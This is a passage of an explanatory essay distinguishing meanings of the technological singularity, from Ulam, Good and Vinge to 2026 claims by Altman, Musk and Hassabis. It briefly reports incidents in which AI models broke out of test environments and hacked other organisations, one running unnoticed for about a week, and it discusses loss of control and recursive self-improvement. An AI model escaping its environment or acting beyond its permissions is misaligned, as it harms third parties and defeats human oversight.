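# Is the singularity a rate of technological change or the uploading of minds?

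## Where the term comes from and what its parts mean

The technological singularity, usually just "the singularity", is a hypothetical turning point at which technology changes human life so deeply that the old patterns of history stop applying. Writers on the subject roughly agree on that, but they use the word in several senses, four of which matter here. It can mean a period when technology advances extraordinarily fast (the rate definition), the point beyond which people can no longer usefully predict the future (the horizon definition), the arrival of minds far more capable than human ones (the superintelligence definition), or the time when people transfer human minds to computers (the uploading definition).

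The differences between the definitions start to matter when someone announces that the singularity has begun, as several heads of technology companies did in 2026. Suppose two people accept the same figures for how fast software is improving, and agree that no machine yet outdoes the best human experts in every field and that nobody has ever moved a mind into a computer. If one uses the rate definition and the other uses the uploading definition, the first will conclude that the singularity has come and the second that it has not. More data will not settle the question, because they already agree on the facts. The SF Encyclopedia, a reference work on science fiction, includes the view that some version of the singularity has already happened, because life with the internet and mobile phones is beyond anything that earlier versions of the same culture could have predicted. That claim is defensible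 under the horizon definition but false under the uploading definition.

### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or has no defined value. The inventor Ray Kurzweil explains it with the function y = 1/x in the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, available from the Kurzweil Library as *The Six Epochs* (2005). At x = 1 the value of y is 1, at x = 0.1 it is 10, and at x = 0.001 it is 1,000. y exceeds any given number when x is close enough to zero, but it has no value at x = 0 because division by zero is undefined. If x is the time left before some date, y grows without limit as that date approaches. Some growth formulas behave this way, but exponential growth does not. Something that doubles every year becomes enormous, but its size is finite on every date.

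Anyone with this picture in mind will think of the singularity as a matter of speed and will probably look for a date. But the function 1/x is also very predictable, since the formula gives its value at every moment before the last. Slow change, meanwhile, can take everyone by surprise. The common phrase "too fast to foresee" therefore combines two separate claims, one about speed and one about predictability.

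Physicists use the word for what lies at the centre of a black hole. When a sufficiently massive star collapses, general relativity (Einstein's theory of gravity) predicts that its matter ends up in zero volume at infinite density. Most physicists take the infinity as a sign that the theory stops working there. The event horizon surrounds the centre at some distance, and nothing inside it can escape, including light. Kurzweil points out that the horizon has a finite size and that the forces are finite wherever one could measure them. An observer outside the horizon can get no information from inside, but a traveller falling into a large enough black hole would cross it without noticing anything special.

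An event horizon limits what an observer can know, depending on where the observer stands. The horizon definition of the singularity comes from this idea, which is different from the runaway curve. Writers who say that people cannot see past the singularity's event horizon are, strictly speaking, mixing up the centre of a black hole, where the theory fails, with the boundary that hides it. This does little harm as long as one remembers that a failing theory and a blocked view are different problems.

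### Von Neumann's remark and Good's argument

The earliest known use of "singularity" for human history is in Stanislaw Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958). Ulam, a mathematician, wrote this memorial article about his friend and fellow mathematician, who had died the year before. In a single sentence, he recalls a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs in their familiar form "could not continue". The sentence follows a worry of von Neumann's that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science, and it gives no date and doesn't mention thinking machines. The wording is Ulam's, although later writers often quote it as von Neumann's.

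There may be more mathematics in the sentence than most of its readers have noticed. An "essential singularity" is a technical term for a point near which a function neither settles towards a value nor simply grows without limit, but takes almost every value there is, over and over. On the next page Ulam describes von Neumann's way of thinking about future events as "a sort of analytic continuation", which is the technique of extending a function beyond the region where one first knows it. That technique cannot carry a function through an essential singularity. If Ulam chose the phrase with this in mind, the remark is about the failure of foresight at least as much as about speed. It is also possible that "essential" is just an adjective. (As a forecaster von Neumann had a mixed record, by Ulam's account: amazingly good on the Second World War, and wrong about the calamity he expected almost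 immediately after it.)

The remark doesn't include a mechanism. The statistician I. J. Good supplied one in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever, and he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. The central passage is better known than the rest of the paper, partly because Vinge (1993) quoted it in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. In it, Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would be a better designer than the people who built it. It could design a machine better than itself, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last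 invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the year 2000.

AI researchers now speak of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work that produces their own better successors. An intelligence explosion is a runaway version of this process. Good's argument gives a good reason to expect a next step, but it does not establish how large each step is or how long it takes, and an explosion depends on both. If each generation brings half the improvement of the one before, the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which never add up to more than 2. Machines could then keep designing better machines forever with only limited total improvement. Good also does not use the word "singularity" in the passage or claim there that the future becomes unknowable.

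### How Vinge joined the two ideas

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, combined von Neumann's word with Good's mechanism. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge remembered first using the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The reasoning was that once there is an intelligence equal to a human one, things will very soon be very different, and the results will be in some sense unknowable because the creative impetus will no longer come from people. Vinge then wrote a 900-word piece for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*, which Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists as a "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The piece predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own,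 and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The image comes from physics and means that nobody can see in. The dictionary's extract from the piece doesn't mention growth curves.

Vinge tied the term to speed in his 1993 essay, written for a symposium sponsored by NASA. In the essay, he argues that technology will produce minds with greater than human intelligence, and that these minds will make progress much faster, partly by creating still more intelligent minds on a still shorter time scale. He compares this to evolution. Animals adapt through trials in the real world, only about as quickly as natural selection can work, whereas people can run through "what if" cases in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could run such trials even faster would differ from humans roughly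 as humans differ from other animals. Vinge concludes that people would then have to discard their existing models of the world. He expected to be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

So three of the definitions already appear in one essay, where Vinge explicitly treats superhuman intelligence as the cause and the extraordinary speed and loss of foresight as its effects. This is why he distanced himself somewhat from von Neumann, who in Vinge's reading "is still thinking of normal progress", whereas "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without superhuman intelligence, fast progress would yield only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. The 2001 interview in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction repeats the distinction. Von Neumann and Vinge both expected an unknowable situation, but for Vinge the fundamental reason was that technology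 creates something smarter than humans.

Vinge used the term less consistently than this suggests. Elsewhere in the 1993 essay, Vinge says "the essence of the Singularity" is the "intellectual runaway", which is Good's intelligence explosion and not the mere existence of a superhuman mind. Such a mind could exist without a runaway, since a machine might surpass every human thinker and then have great difficulty building its own successor. Elon University's profile of Vinge gives yet another reason for the name, quoting Vinge as saying that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". On this account, the name refers to the limit of what can be known, while the event itself is the arrival of the new minds. Someone who quotes Vinge in support of a definition should say which of these passages they mean.

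### Four routes, and the one that is missing

Vinge thought there were several ways to get to superhuman intelligence, and counted their number as a reason for confidence that one of them would work. The 1993 essay lists four:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The interfaces between people and computers become so intimate that one can reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent.
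- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

All but the biological route depend largely on better computer hardware. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence would very likely be much easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in the human case. Most people who talk about the singularity now have only AI in mind. The essay suggests modest projects, including chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, better software for groups, and a direct link to the brain that might carry 100 bits per second and help stroke patients communicate. Vinge also thought that the internet might bring on the singularity first.

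The usual term now for a mind far more capable than any human's is superintelligence. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind of human quality that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of better quality. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind, which would probably not produce any human insight even if it ran at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life.

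Mind uploading means copying or moving a person's mind into a computer in a way that the person is supposed to survive. Its technical core is whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces how one particular brain works. Even a finished emulation would leave open whether the person had survived, because that depends on what makes someone the same person over time. Vinge does not include uploading among the four routes. He comes close to the subject late in the essay, where he wonders what happens when "pieces of ego can be copied and merged", but he treats this as a feature of life among strongly superhuman minds, not as a way of reaching them.

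Uploading and superintelligence could also, in principle, each happen without the other. A faithful emulation of an ordinary brain, running at ordinary speed, would be no more intelligent than the original, so it would not be the singularity by Vinge's standard. Superhuman AI could arrive without anyone having emulated a human brain. An emulation that ran a million times faster than its original would involve both, since it would have what Vinge calls weak superhumanity.

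### Kurzweil's period of rapid change

Other writers soon used the term for rapid technological change alone, without the superhuman minds. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction cites a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler in the magazine *Analog*. The story describes the singularity as a time when technology changes so quickly that the effort to keep up will overwhelm people, and credits the idea to "Vernor and Vinge", as if Vernor Vinge were two people.

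In the best-known statement of this kind, Kurzweil's first chapter defines the singularity as a future period in which "the pace of technological change will be so rapid, its impact so deep", that it transforms human life irreversibly. Unlike Vinge, Kurzweil describes a period rather than an event, and the defining sentence doesn't mention superhuman intelligence. Kurzweil does expect machines to exceed human intelligence, and describes the singularity as the culmination of a merger between people and their technology. But someone could accept the definition as worded and reject both predictions.

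Kurzweil also claims von Neumann as a predecessor, and takes from the remark the idea that human progress is exponential. But Ulam's sentence describes progress only as "ever accelerating", which fits exponential growth and many other curves, including some that reach infinity on a definite date. Kurzweil predicts in the chapter that growth rates will look vertical before the middle of the century but remain finite, and that history will appear to break only from the point of view of humans who have not enhanced themselves. He also does not accept the horizon in its strict form, since he calls it "difficult, although not impossible" to look beyond it.

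Kurzweil's definition therefore lacks the precision of the mathematical term, which refers to an identifiable point where a function breaks down, such as x = 0 for 1/x. A curve that is merely very steep has no such point, so someone has to decide how steep is steep enough, and the definition gives no figure. In a dialogue at the end of the chapter, an imaginary reader called Molly asks how she will know when the singularity is upon her. Kurzweil tells her she will know it is coming when she has a million e-mails in her in-box, and she replies that it sounds as though they are just about there.

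## How to tell which meaning a speaker has in mind

Kurzweil's joke about e-mail works because he and Molly have no agreed test that she can hold him to. Several writers have listed the meanings of "singularity", partly to help such conversations make progress. Their lists differ in length mainly because the writers disagree about what should count as a meaning.

### The catalogues

Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who has long argued that superhuman AI would be dangerous, sorted talk about the singularity into three schools of thought. He gave each school a core claim and a strong claim that goes well beyond it:

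| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to how much is coming | Progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so people can predict fairly precisely when a technology will arrive |
| Event horizon | Minds better than human ones will make a future that differs in kind from the present | Only a mind as clever as a superhuman one could know what it would do, so the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable |
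| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process races to superintelligence before it meets physical limits |

The core claims support one another. If technology speeds up, people will build better minds sooner, those minds can build still better ones, and a world they shape will probably look strange to humans. But the strong claims conflict, as Yudkowsky shows with the example of someone who makes predictions about 2099 by extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts both the strong event-horizon claim, that such predictions are impossible, and the strong explosion claim, that progress outpaces the old curve once machines do the research.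 So anyone who offers a precise timetable for life after superintelligence and also says that nobody can predict what comes after it has mixed two schools and must give up one of the claims.

Let k be the average number of further improvements of similar size that each improvement triggers. Yudkowsky's condition for the strong explosion claim is that k is more than 1.000. One initial improvement leads to 1 + k + k² + … improvements in all. If k is below 1, the process dies out, and the total is finite at 1/(1 − k), which is 10 for k = 0.9. Gains that halve with each generation, as in the earlier example, are the case k = 0.5. If k is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until physics or a shortage of something stops it. Evidence can inform estimates of k, and much of the argument about AI in late 2026 was about its size, though people seldom put it that way.

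Yudkowsky kept his list short by including only positions with premises and conclusions. The Extropians, an early group enthusiastic about using technology to overcome human limits, had defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. Yudkowsky left this definition out because he found no conclusion that followed from it.

Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, let it back in. Anders Sandberg, who wrote the paper in 2010 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted to record how people use the term, and collected nine meanings from the literature:

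- **A. Accelerating change.** Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it. Sandberg names Kurzweil and John Smart as proponents.
- **B. Self-improving technology.** Better technology lets people develop the next technology faster.
- **C. Intelligence explosion.** Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop, as Good and Yudkowsky describe.
- **D. Emergence of superintelligence.** The singularity is the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, which was how the Singularity Institute, a research group, defined it.
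- **E. Prediction horizon.** Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict from present knowledge. Sandberg gives Vinge as the source.
- **F. Phase transition.** Life shifts to a new form of organisation, for instance because posthumans or artificial intelligences succeed humanity.
- **G. Complexity disaster.** Growing interconnection brings larger payoffs and more instability, until a crisis forces the system to behave differently.
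- **H. Inflexion point.** Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the point where it stops speeding up and begins to slow down.
- **I. Infinite progress.** The rate of progress in some field reaches infinity in a finite time. Sandberg adds that few people, if any, find this plausible.

The rate definition covers A and B, the horizon definition is E, and the superintelligence definition is D. F and G fit none of the four definitions well. Someone who looks for H watches for the end of acceleration, so a believer in A could look at a graph and say the singularity is beginning, while a believer in H could look at the same graph and say it will soon be over.

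Sandberg also separates C from D, which Yudkowsky treats as one, and one of the simplest models in the paper shows why the distinction is useful. Suppose human intelligence stays at a constant level X while machine intelligence grows linearly as a + bt. The machines overtake people at t = (X − a)/b. If X is 100, a is 0 and b is 2 per year, that happens in year 50, and the machines gain 2 points a year both before and after. This is a superintelligence singularity without acceleration or runaway growth. It might still surprise everyone, because people notice small differences in ability near their own level much more readily than differences far below it.

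Sandberg adds some distinctions that apply across the meanings on the list. A singularity might be local, when one system or small group takes off, or global, when the whole economy does. It might happen at the speed of computers or at the pace of historical change. Writers also disagree about whether a single event or a long trend is what matters.

In their 2012 introduction to the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, Amnon Eden and colleagues instead named three features that the various hypotheses have in common: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. The list helps readers recognise a singularity hypothesis, but a list of common features tends to hide disagreements between the hypotheses. For example, the straight-line model above has superintelligence without acceleration, and Altman's version, discussed below, has acceleration but, by his own account, no sudden break.

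### What the lists leave out

None of the three catalogues includes uploading as a definition. Sandberg does discuss brain emulation, but as a cause. If people could copy minds, as AI or as emulated brains, the supply of skilled thinkers would no longer depend on raising and educating children, and extremely rapid growth would become likely. Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, also suggests that progress towards AI or brain emulation might be evidence for or against a coming singularity. Something can't very well be evidence for itself, so Sandberg evidently uses the word to mean something other than brain emulation.

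The omission is good evidence of what specialists mean, at least those who build or criticise models of growth and intelligence, but much weaker evidence of what everybody else means. Sandberg collected meanings from the literature, which is a poor guide to conversation. Yudkowsky's rule would have excluded "the singularity is when people move into computers" anyway, because it is a definition without an argument. People do connect the singularity with uploading, and the computer scientist Jon Crowcroft complained about this in 2026 in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*.

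### Four questions for any statement

A catalogue helps only if one can match a statement to an entry, and public figures rarely say which entry they mean. Four questions usually narrow it down. What quantity or event is the speaker claiming? Does it happen at a moment or over a period? Does it happen to humanity or to individuals? And what observation would show that the claim is false? The answers for the main meanings look like this:

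| Meaning | What has to happen | Moment or period | To whom | What would show that it has not come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | Technology changes extraordinarily fast | Period | Humanity | Measured rates of change stay within their earlier range |
| Horizon | Useful forecasts stop being possible | Either | Whoever is forecasting | Forecasters keep getting important things right |
| Superintelligence | A mind far more capable than any human exists | Moment | Humanity | Human experts still outdo every machine in major fields |
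| Intelligence explosion | AI systems design better successors in a runaway loop | Period with a beginning | Humanity | Gains shrink from one generation to the next |
| Uploading | A person moves into a computer and survives | A moment for each person | Individuals first | Nobody has made the move |

Asking whether the singularity could happen to a single person is mainly useful when the speaker may mean uploading. One person could in principle upload while everyone else carried on as before, and it would be odd to say that "we" were then in the singularity. The most important question is what observation would count against the speaker's claim. A speaker who cannot name one has expressed a mood and given listeners nothing to check.

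When someone doesn't define the singularity, the evidence they cite is often the best clue to what they mean. Someone who cites the speed of new releases probably means the rate of technological change, while someone who cites a machine beating the best mathematicians is closer to meaning superintelligence.

### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis claimed

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said "We are now, like, in the singularity" in Morse's interview *Sam Altman* (2026) on the podcast *Relentless*. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as adding, "This is the moment". By "moment" he seems to have meant something like an era, though the word suggests a single event. According to The News International's *Why Sam Altman thinks AI singularity isn't as ‘terrifying’*, he said in the same interview that AI was moving along an exponential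 curve with no single tipping point, and spoke of a decisive period in which the curve could go one way or another.

The table rules out several other readings. Altman cannot have meant that machines already surpass people at everything, since IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* reports that in 2025 he predicted this for 2030. He also cannot have meant the strict form of the horizon definition, under which nobody can see past the singularity, because he added a forecast that the singularity would be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world".

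Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity*, from June 2025, is a better guide to what he believes. Its most quoted line, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", gave The Debrief its headline, *We Are Past the Event Horizon*. The line suggests the horizon definition, but the essay's argument is about the speed of research. In a passage that Fortune (2025) quotes, Altman wrote that scientists were already telling OpenAI that AI had made them two or three times more productive, and that if AI lets people do ten years of research in one year, or in a month, AI will improve faster still. He called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and, as Shivam points out in *AI singularity explained*, said explicitly that it differs from an AI system rewriting its own code without human help.

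The most charitable reading of "we are in the singularity" is that AI now helps people do AI research and that progress is speeding up as a result. This is a claim about the rate of progress and its cause. It is much less dramatic than the podcast sentence, and it could be false. Researchers might feel three times more productive without producing three times as much, or their problems might be getting harder as quickly as their output grows.

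Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Altman's gradual version with Kurzweil's, describing the latter as an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress. This contrast is too sharp, because Kurzweil's own definition also describes a period, with growth that stays finite throughout. Altman is fairly close to Kurzweil on suddenness, whereas Vinge expected a real break.

Elon Musk gives much less evidence of which meaning he has in mind. His post of 22 July 2026 reads, in full, "We are in the Singularity". Some reports say he was agreeing with Altman, but he posted it three days before the interview came out. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Musk was replying to someone else's post about recent AI advances. Live Science adds that these included solutions to open mathematical problems and that summer's security incidents, in which AI models broke out of test environments and hacked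 other organisations. In all of these cases AI did more than people had assumed it could, which fits the rate definition, the horizon definition and the early stages of an intelligence explosion about equally well.

Musk had also declared something similar in January, as IBTimes UK notes. The two statements are consistent if the singularity is a period, though the second adds little. If it is a moment, July's events can't have shown that it had come, because Musk had already announced it. He doesn't explain in his posts what would have changed his mind in between.

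Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in May that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". According to Shivam, he called the current progress of AI agents a dress rehearsal. Both images put the main event in the future. Live Science lists Hassabis among those who think the early stages have already begun, which is also a fair reading, because foothills are arguably part of the mountain. The foothills metaphor doesn't specify how far off the singularity is or what it would consist of. It is the most cautious of the three statements and the hardest to refute, because the early stages could last a very long time.

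Shivam counts a fourth declaration, by Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, who said in March that AI had effectively reached artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly the ability to do whatever a human mind can). But AGI means matching people, and someone can say AI has reached it without believing in any kind of singularity. Huang apparently doesn't believe in one, since The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that he later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up".

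### What the critics were answering

Most of the experts journalists asked about Altman's remark disagreed with it, but they were often answering different questions. Some may disagree with him only about what "singularity" means.

TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as answering "No, and nor does Altman". His evidence was that a month earlier Altman had said AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. If the singularity requires AI that does the research, Altman's forecast supports Russell, because it puts that requirement nearly two years in the future. If it means a period in which research speeds up with AI's help, Altman can sincerely believe that it has begun and still stand by his forecast. Russell and Altman could agree on what AI can do today and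 what it will do in 2028, yet mean different things by "singularity".

"Rapid progress is not itself the singularity," said Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety at the University of Louisville. This is about as pure a dispute over a word as one could ask for. No measurement of speed could move Yampolskiy, since he is rejecting the rate definition outright. Others adopt it just as firmly. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?*, defines the singularity as a period of economic growth so rapid that "the intuitions of standard economics begin to crumble". The two men could look at the same growth figures forever without settling anything. (Altman would still have some work to do under Pethokoukis's definition, which asks for rapid growth in the economy. Rapid growth in the abilities of AI models is a different thing.)

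The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the singularity to falling into a black hole, where the traveller passes the event horizon without noticing and can never come back. The comparison implies that people inside might never notice the crossing. Bostrom's horizon is a point of no return, whereas Vinge's is a limit on what people can foresee. The two are different because a society might be unable to turn back from a future that it sees quite clearly. Bostrom also made a factual claim, that current systems show only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement because they lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job, which engineers can test for. In an interview quoted by The Week, he said that working with one of these systems is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

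The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) answers no for a similar reason, which is that AI cannot yet learn as it runs or make itself smarter. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, two professors there, also argue, in remarks that The Week quotes, that humans and machines can't be ranked on a single scale, because AI is far ahead of people at some tasks and hopeless at others that any child can do. If they are right, there is no obvious point at which AI would meet the superintelligence definition, and no one can check whether it "surpasses human intelligence" without a list of abilities. The definition would still be useful, because nearly everyone would agree that a machine met it if it beat the best people at everything on a long list.

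The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus came closest to sorting the meanings himself. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he complains that none of the executives had defined the term, then tests several definitions. If it means technology beyond human control, he replies that people can still switch the systems off. If it means humans merging with AI through brain-computer interfaces, which is how he reports Kurzweil's view from an interview, he says that plainly hasn't happened. He also doesn't think people have lost the ability to look ahead. For Good's ultraintelligent machine, he uses ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, including writing Oscar-quality film scripts and making Nobel-worthy discoveries. By his count, AI could do no more than two.

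This is a strong way to argue, because the conclusion holds whichever definition Altman had in mind, provided that the list is complete. But Marcus never tests the claim that technology is simply advancing extraordinarily fast, which is the meaning that best fits Altman's words. He considers growth that "accelerates beyond human control", but his answer deals only with control. He does cite companies that are rehiring people after boasting that AI would replace them, which is some evidence against very rapid economic change but little evidence about how fast the models are improving.

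People discussed control so often that summer that it became, in effect, another definition of the singularity. James Barrat, who has written for years about the dangers of AI, sided with Altman, arguing that AI had already "slipped from our control". Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that losing control of an AI would be only part of the singularity, and that the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. The economist Ajay Agrawal objected that AI systems "do not want anything". But Good's argument doesn't depend on machines wanting anything, because a system that designed better systems at its owners' request would start the same loop.

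Barrat and Marcus also mean different things by control. Marcus means the ability to switch a system off, which people clearly had. TechCentral points out that in one of the incidents nobody stopped the AI for about a week because nobody knew what it was doing. Both observations are correct, so anyone using loss of control as a test would have to decide which kind counts.

### Disputes that evidence could settle

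TechCentral found two people who use the same meaning but disagree about the facts. Steven Boykey Sidley, a South African technology writer and investor, and Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, both judge the singularity by recursive self-improvement. Sidley says it has begun, because Claude, Anthropic's AI model, will design and write its own next version with people playing only a minor part. Rosman would not confidently say so. Sidley's best evidence was Anthropic's disclosure that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. But writing code is only one part of making a successor, as TechCentral observes. Someone also has to choose the architecture and the training data, and to evaluate and align the result. Sidley was talking about the next version, so his claim was partly a forecast, and people inside Anthropic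 could check it before anyone else. Rosman worries that the public will depend on what the companies choose to disclose.

Speakers who use the same measure can still define it differently. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam notes that people use "recursive self-improvement" for everything from AI that makes human researchers more productive to AI that improves itself unaided. Altman's "larval version" belongs at the weak end of that range. Two people who both say that recursive self-improvement has started may differ in meaning almost as much as two people who both say "singularity".

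Naam avoids the problem by asking how strong the loop is. He estimated in September 2026 that it would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. On Yudkowsky's scale this would put k at very roughly 0.1 to 0.2, so the further improvements that follow from each improvement would eventually add only 11 to 25 per cent to it. His reasons include diminishing returns in AI research and the fact that each advance needs more money and computing power. He also saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating.

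METR, an evaluation group with access to unpublished Anthropic data, disagreed on that last point. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, an account of the debate from November, METR described an acceleration that began in late 2025 and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of it. The blog cautions that METR relied on Anthropic's own measure of capability and that outsiders cannot check the data. If METR is right, Naam was wrong about the acceleration but could still be right about the runaway, because AI can cause most of a speed-up while k remains below 1. Showing that an explosion was under way would require evidence that the gains feed back strongly enough to sustain the process without ever larger inputs of people, chips and money.

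Answers of this kind go out of date quickly. Marcus made his count in the summer. By October an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, and Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* was asking Altman's question again, citing that result as part of its evidence. The discovery bears directly on at least one of Marcus's ten tasks but not on Yampolskiy's objection, which would stand however fast discoveries came.

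Some forecasters name specific capabilities instead of waiting for agreement on what "singularity" means. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of predictions from November 2026, has a section headed "Time Until What?" and distinguishes AI that can fully automate AI research from AI that can do every task a person can do on a computer. He puts the chance that the first arrives in 2027 at somewhat under one half.

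## How mind uploading became attached to the word

Forecasts like these are about what machines will be able to do. Many people who hear the word "singularity" think first about what will happen to them, and some picture themselves living on inside a computer. Vinge did not include mind uploading in his list of four routes to superhuman intelligence. It entered the subject as an answer to the question of what would be left for people to do once machines were far more capable than they are.

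### Moravec's way of keeping up

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave his answer in the book *Mind Children* (1988). In *After Life* (1989), his short version of the book, he calculated that a personal computer would match the processing power of a human brain in about forty years. He expected the machines that followed to design still smarter ones. The prospect disappointed him because he thought a very long life would have little point if he had to spend it listening to machines explain their discoveries in baby talk.

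Moravec first considered less drastic remedies. Genetic engineers might produce better people, but those people's brains would still consist of neurons, which switch fewer than a thousand times a second, while computer components already switched billions of times. A surgeon might transplant a human brain into a robot body, but the brain would be as limited as before. So he asked how to get the mind out of the brain.

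In his procedure the patient stays awake. A robot surgeon opens the skull and lays a hand covered in microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments scan the top few millimetres, and the surgeon writes a program that models how that layer behaves. While the patient holds down a button, the program's output overrides the signals from the real tissue, and the patient should notice no difference. The surgeon then makes the connection permanent, removes the layer of cells and moves down to the next one. At the end the skull is empty and the body dies. After a moment of darkness, the patient looks out through the eyes of a new robot body.

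After the operation, the person can think a thousand times faster, store backup copies and merge memories with other people. Moravec expected this merging to become so extensive that life, death and identity would lose their present meaning, which makes this a strange kind of personal survival. Enthusiasts later named the operation after him, as in *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure*. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books found the surgery horrific and summarized the argument as joining the computers if we cannot beat them.

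In this argument the superintelligent machines come first, and uploading is a way for individuals to catch up with them. Moravec uses the same order in *The Universal Robot*, which he probably presented at the 1993 NASA symposium where Vinge gave his essay. In that paper's timetable, robots can replace people in every essential task after 2050. Industry moves into space, Earth becomes a kind of nature reserve for the humans who remain, and people who want to leave can upload their minds. If the surgery turned out to be impossible, the machines would leave without them. Neither *After Life* nor the account of uploading in *The Universal Robot* calls any of this a singularity.

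Vinge had written one of the earlier versions of the idea himself. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec credits Vinge's story *True Names* with a particularly gentle method of transfer. In the story, an old woman with advancing senility connects her brain to a computer network. Each time she loses an ability, she writes a program to replace it, and she hopes to finish before her body dies. So Vinge already knew the idea when he left uploading out of the four routes in 1993. Readers who knew both the story and the essay had a good reason to connect the two, although the essay's argument doesn't depend on the connection.

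### Two entries in one glossary

The Extropians, whose definition of the singularity Yudkowsky left off his list, read both writers. Max More, a philosopher and one of the group's founders, compiled a glossary of its vocabulary in the early 1990s and later revised it (More, 2001). The glossary defines the singularity as a point or short period when development speeds up so much that nobody can reliably conceive of anything beyond it. It lists the forces behind the singularity as nanotechnology, neuroscience, AI "and perhaps uploading". Uploading has its own entry, which gives easier upgrades and backups as the reasons for doing it.

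*Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, the edited copy of the group's FAQ by Krieger, Forste and colleagues, treats uploading and the singularity more separately. One answer explains uploading as the gradual replacement of neurons by tiny computers, following Moravec. Another explains the singularity as the time of fastest technological progress, adds Vinge's horizon as a different definition, and doesn't mention uploading. It gives the usual guess for the date as about 2035 and supports this with a trend in computing power.

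In the 1990s, uploading and the singularity were separate ideas that the same people liked. They read about both in the same magazine and hoped to live to see both. Outsiders who met the group would have heard about the two ideas together. Much of the association probably began this way, though it is hard to prove.

### More's three singularities

Max More already saw that people meant different things by "singularity". In 2002, when Ray Kurzweil asked him to define it, he gave three definitions in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*.

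One definition was the horizon, which he pictured as a wall. Some people gave the wall a fixed date, but More pointed out that it might also move. As change speeds up, people can foresee fewer years ahead, but the limit of what they can foresee still moves forward as time passes.

He also described an "AI-Singularity", which he associated with Moravec. In this version, superintelligent AI follows immediately from human-level AI and leaves humanity behind, with no guarantee that humans have a place in what comes next. More adds that in some happier versions the AIs kindly raise humans to their level by uploading them. This is the only mention of uploading in his three definitions, and it describes how AIs might rescue humans after a singularity that would happen with or without uploading.

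More himself expected a surge, in which technology would keep accelerating, though never at an infinite rate, and would make people ageless and superintelligent within a historically short time. He thought people would change in stages and at different times, probably gaining very long lives before superintelligence. His best guess was the middle of the century, but he insisted that the surge was not inevitable, since it would take a great deal of work and some luck.

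Defining the singularity as a wall, a runaway or a surge does not require anyone to be uploaded. But More's surge ends with people who no longer age, and uploading is one obvious way to achieve that. The more a definition focuses on what people will become, the easier it is to add uploading to it.

### Kurzweil's merger

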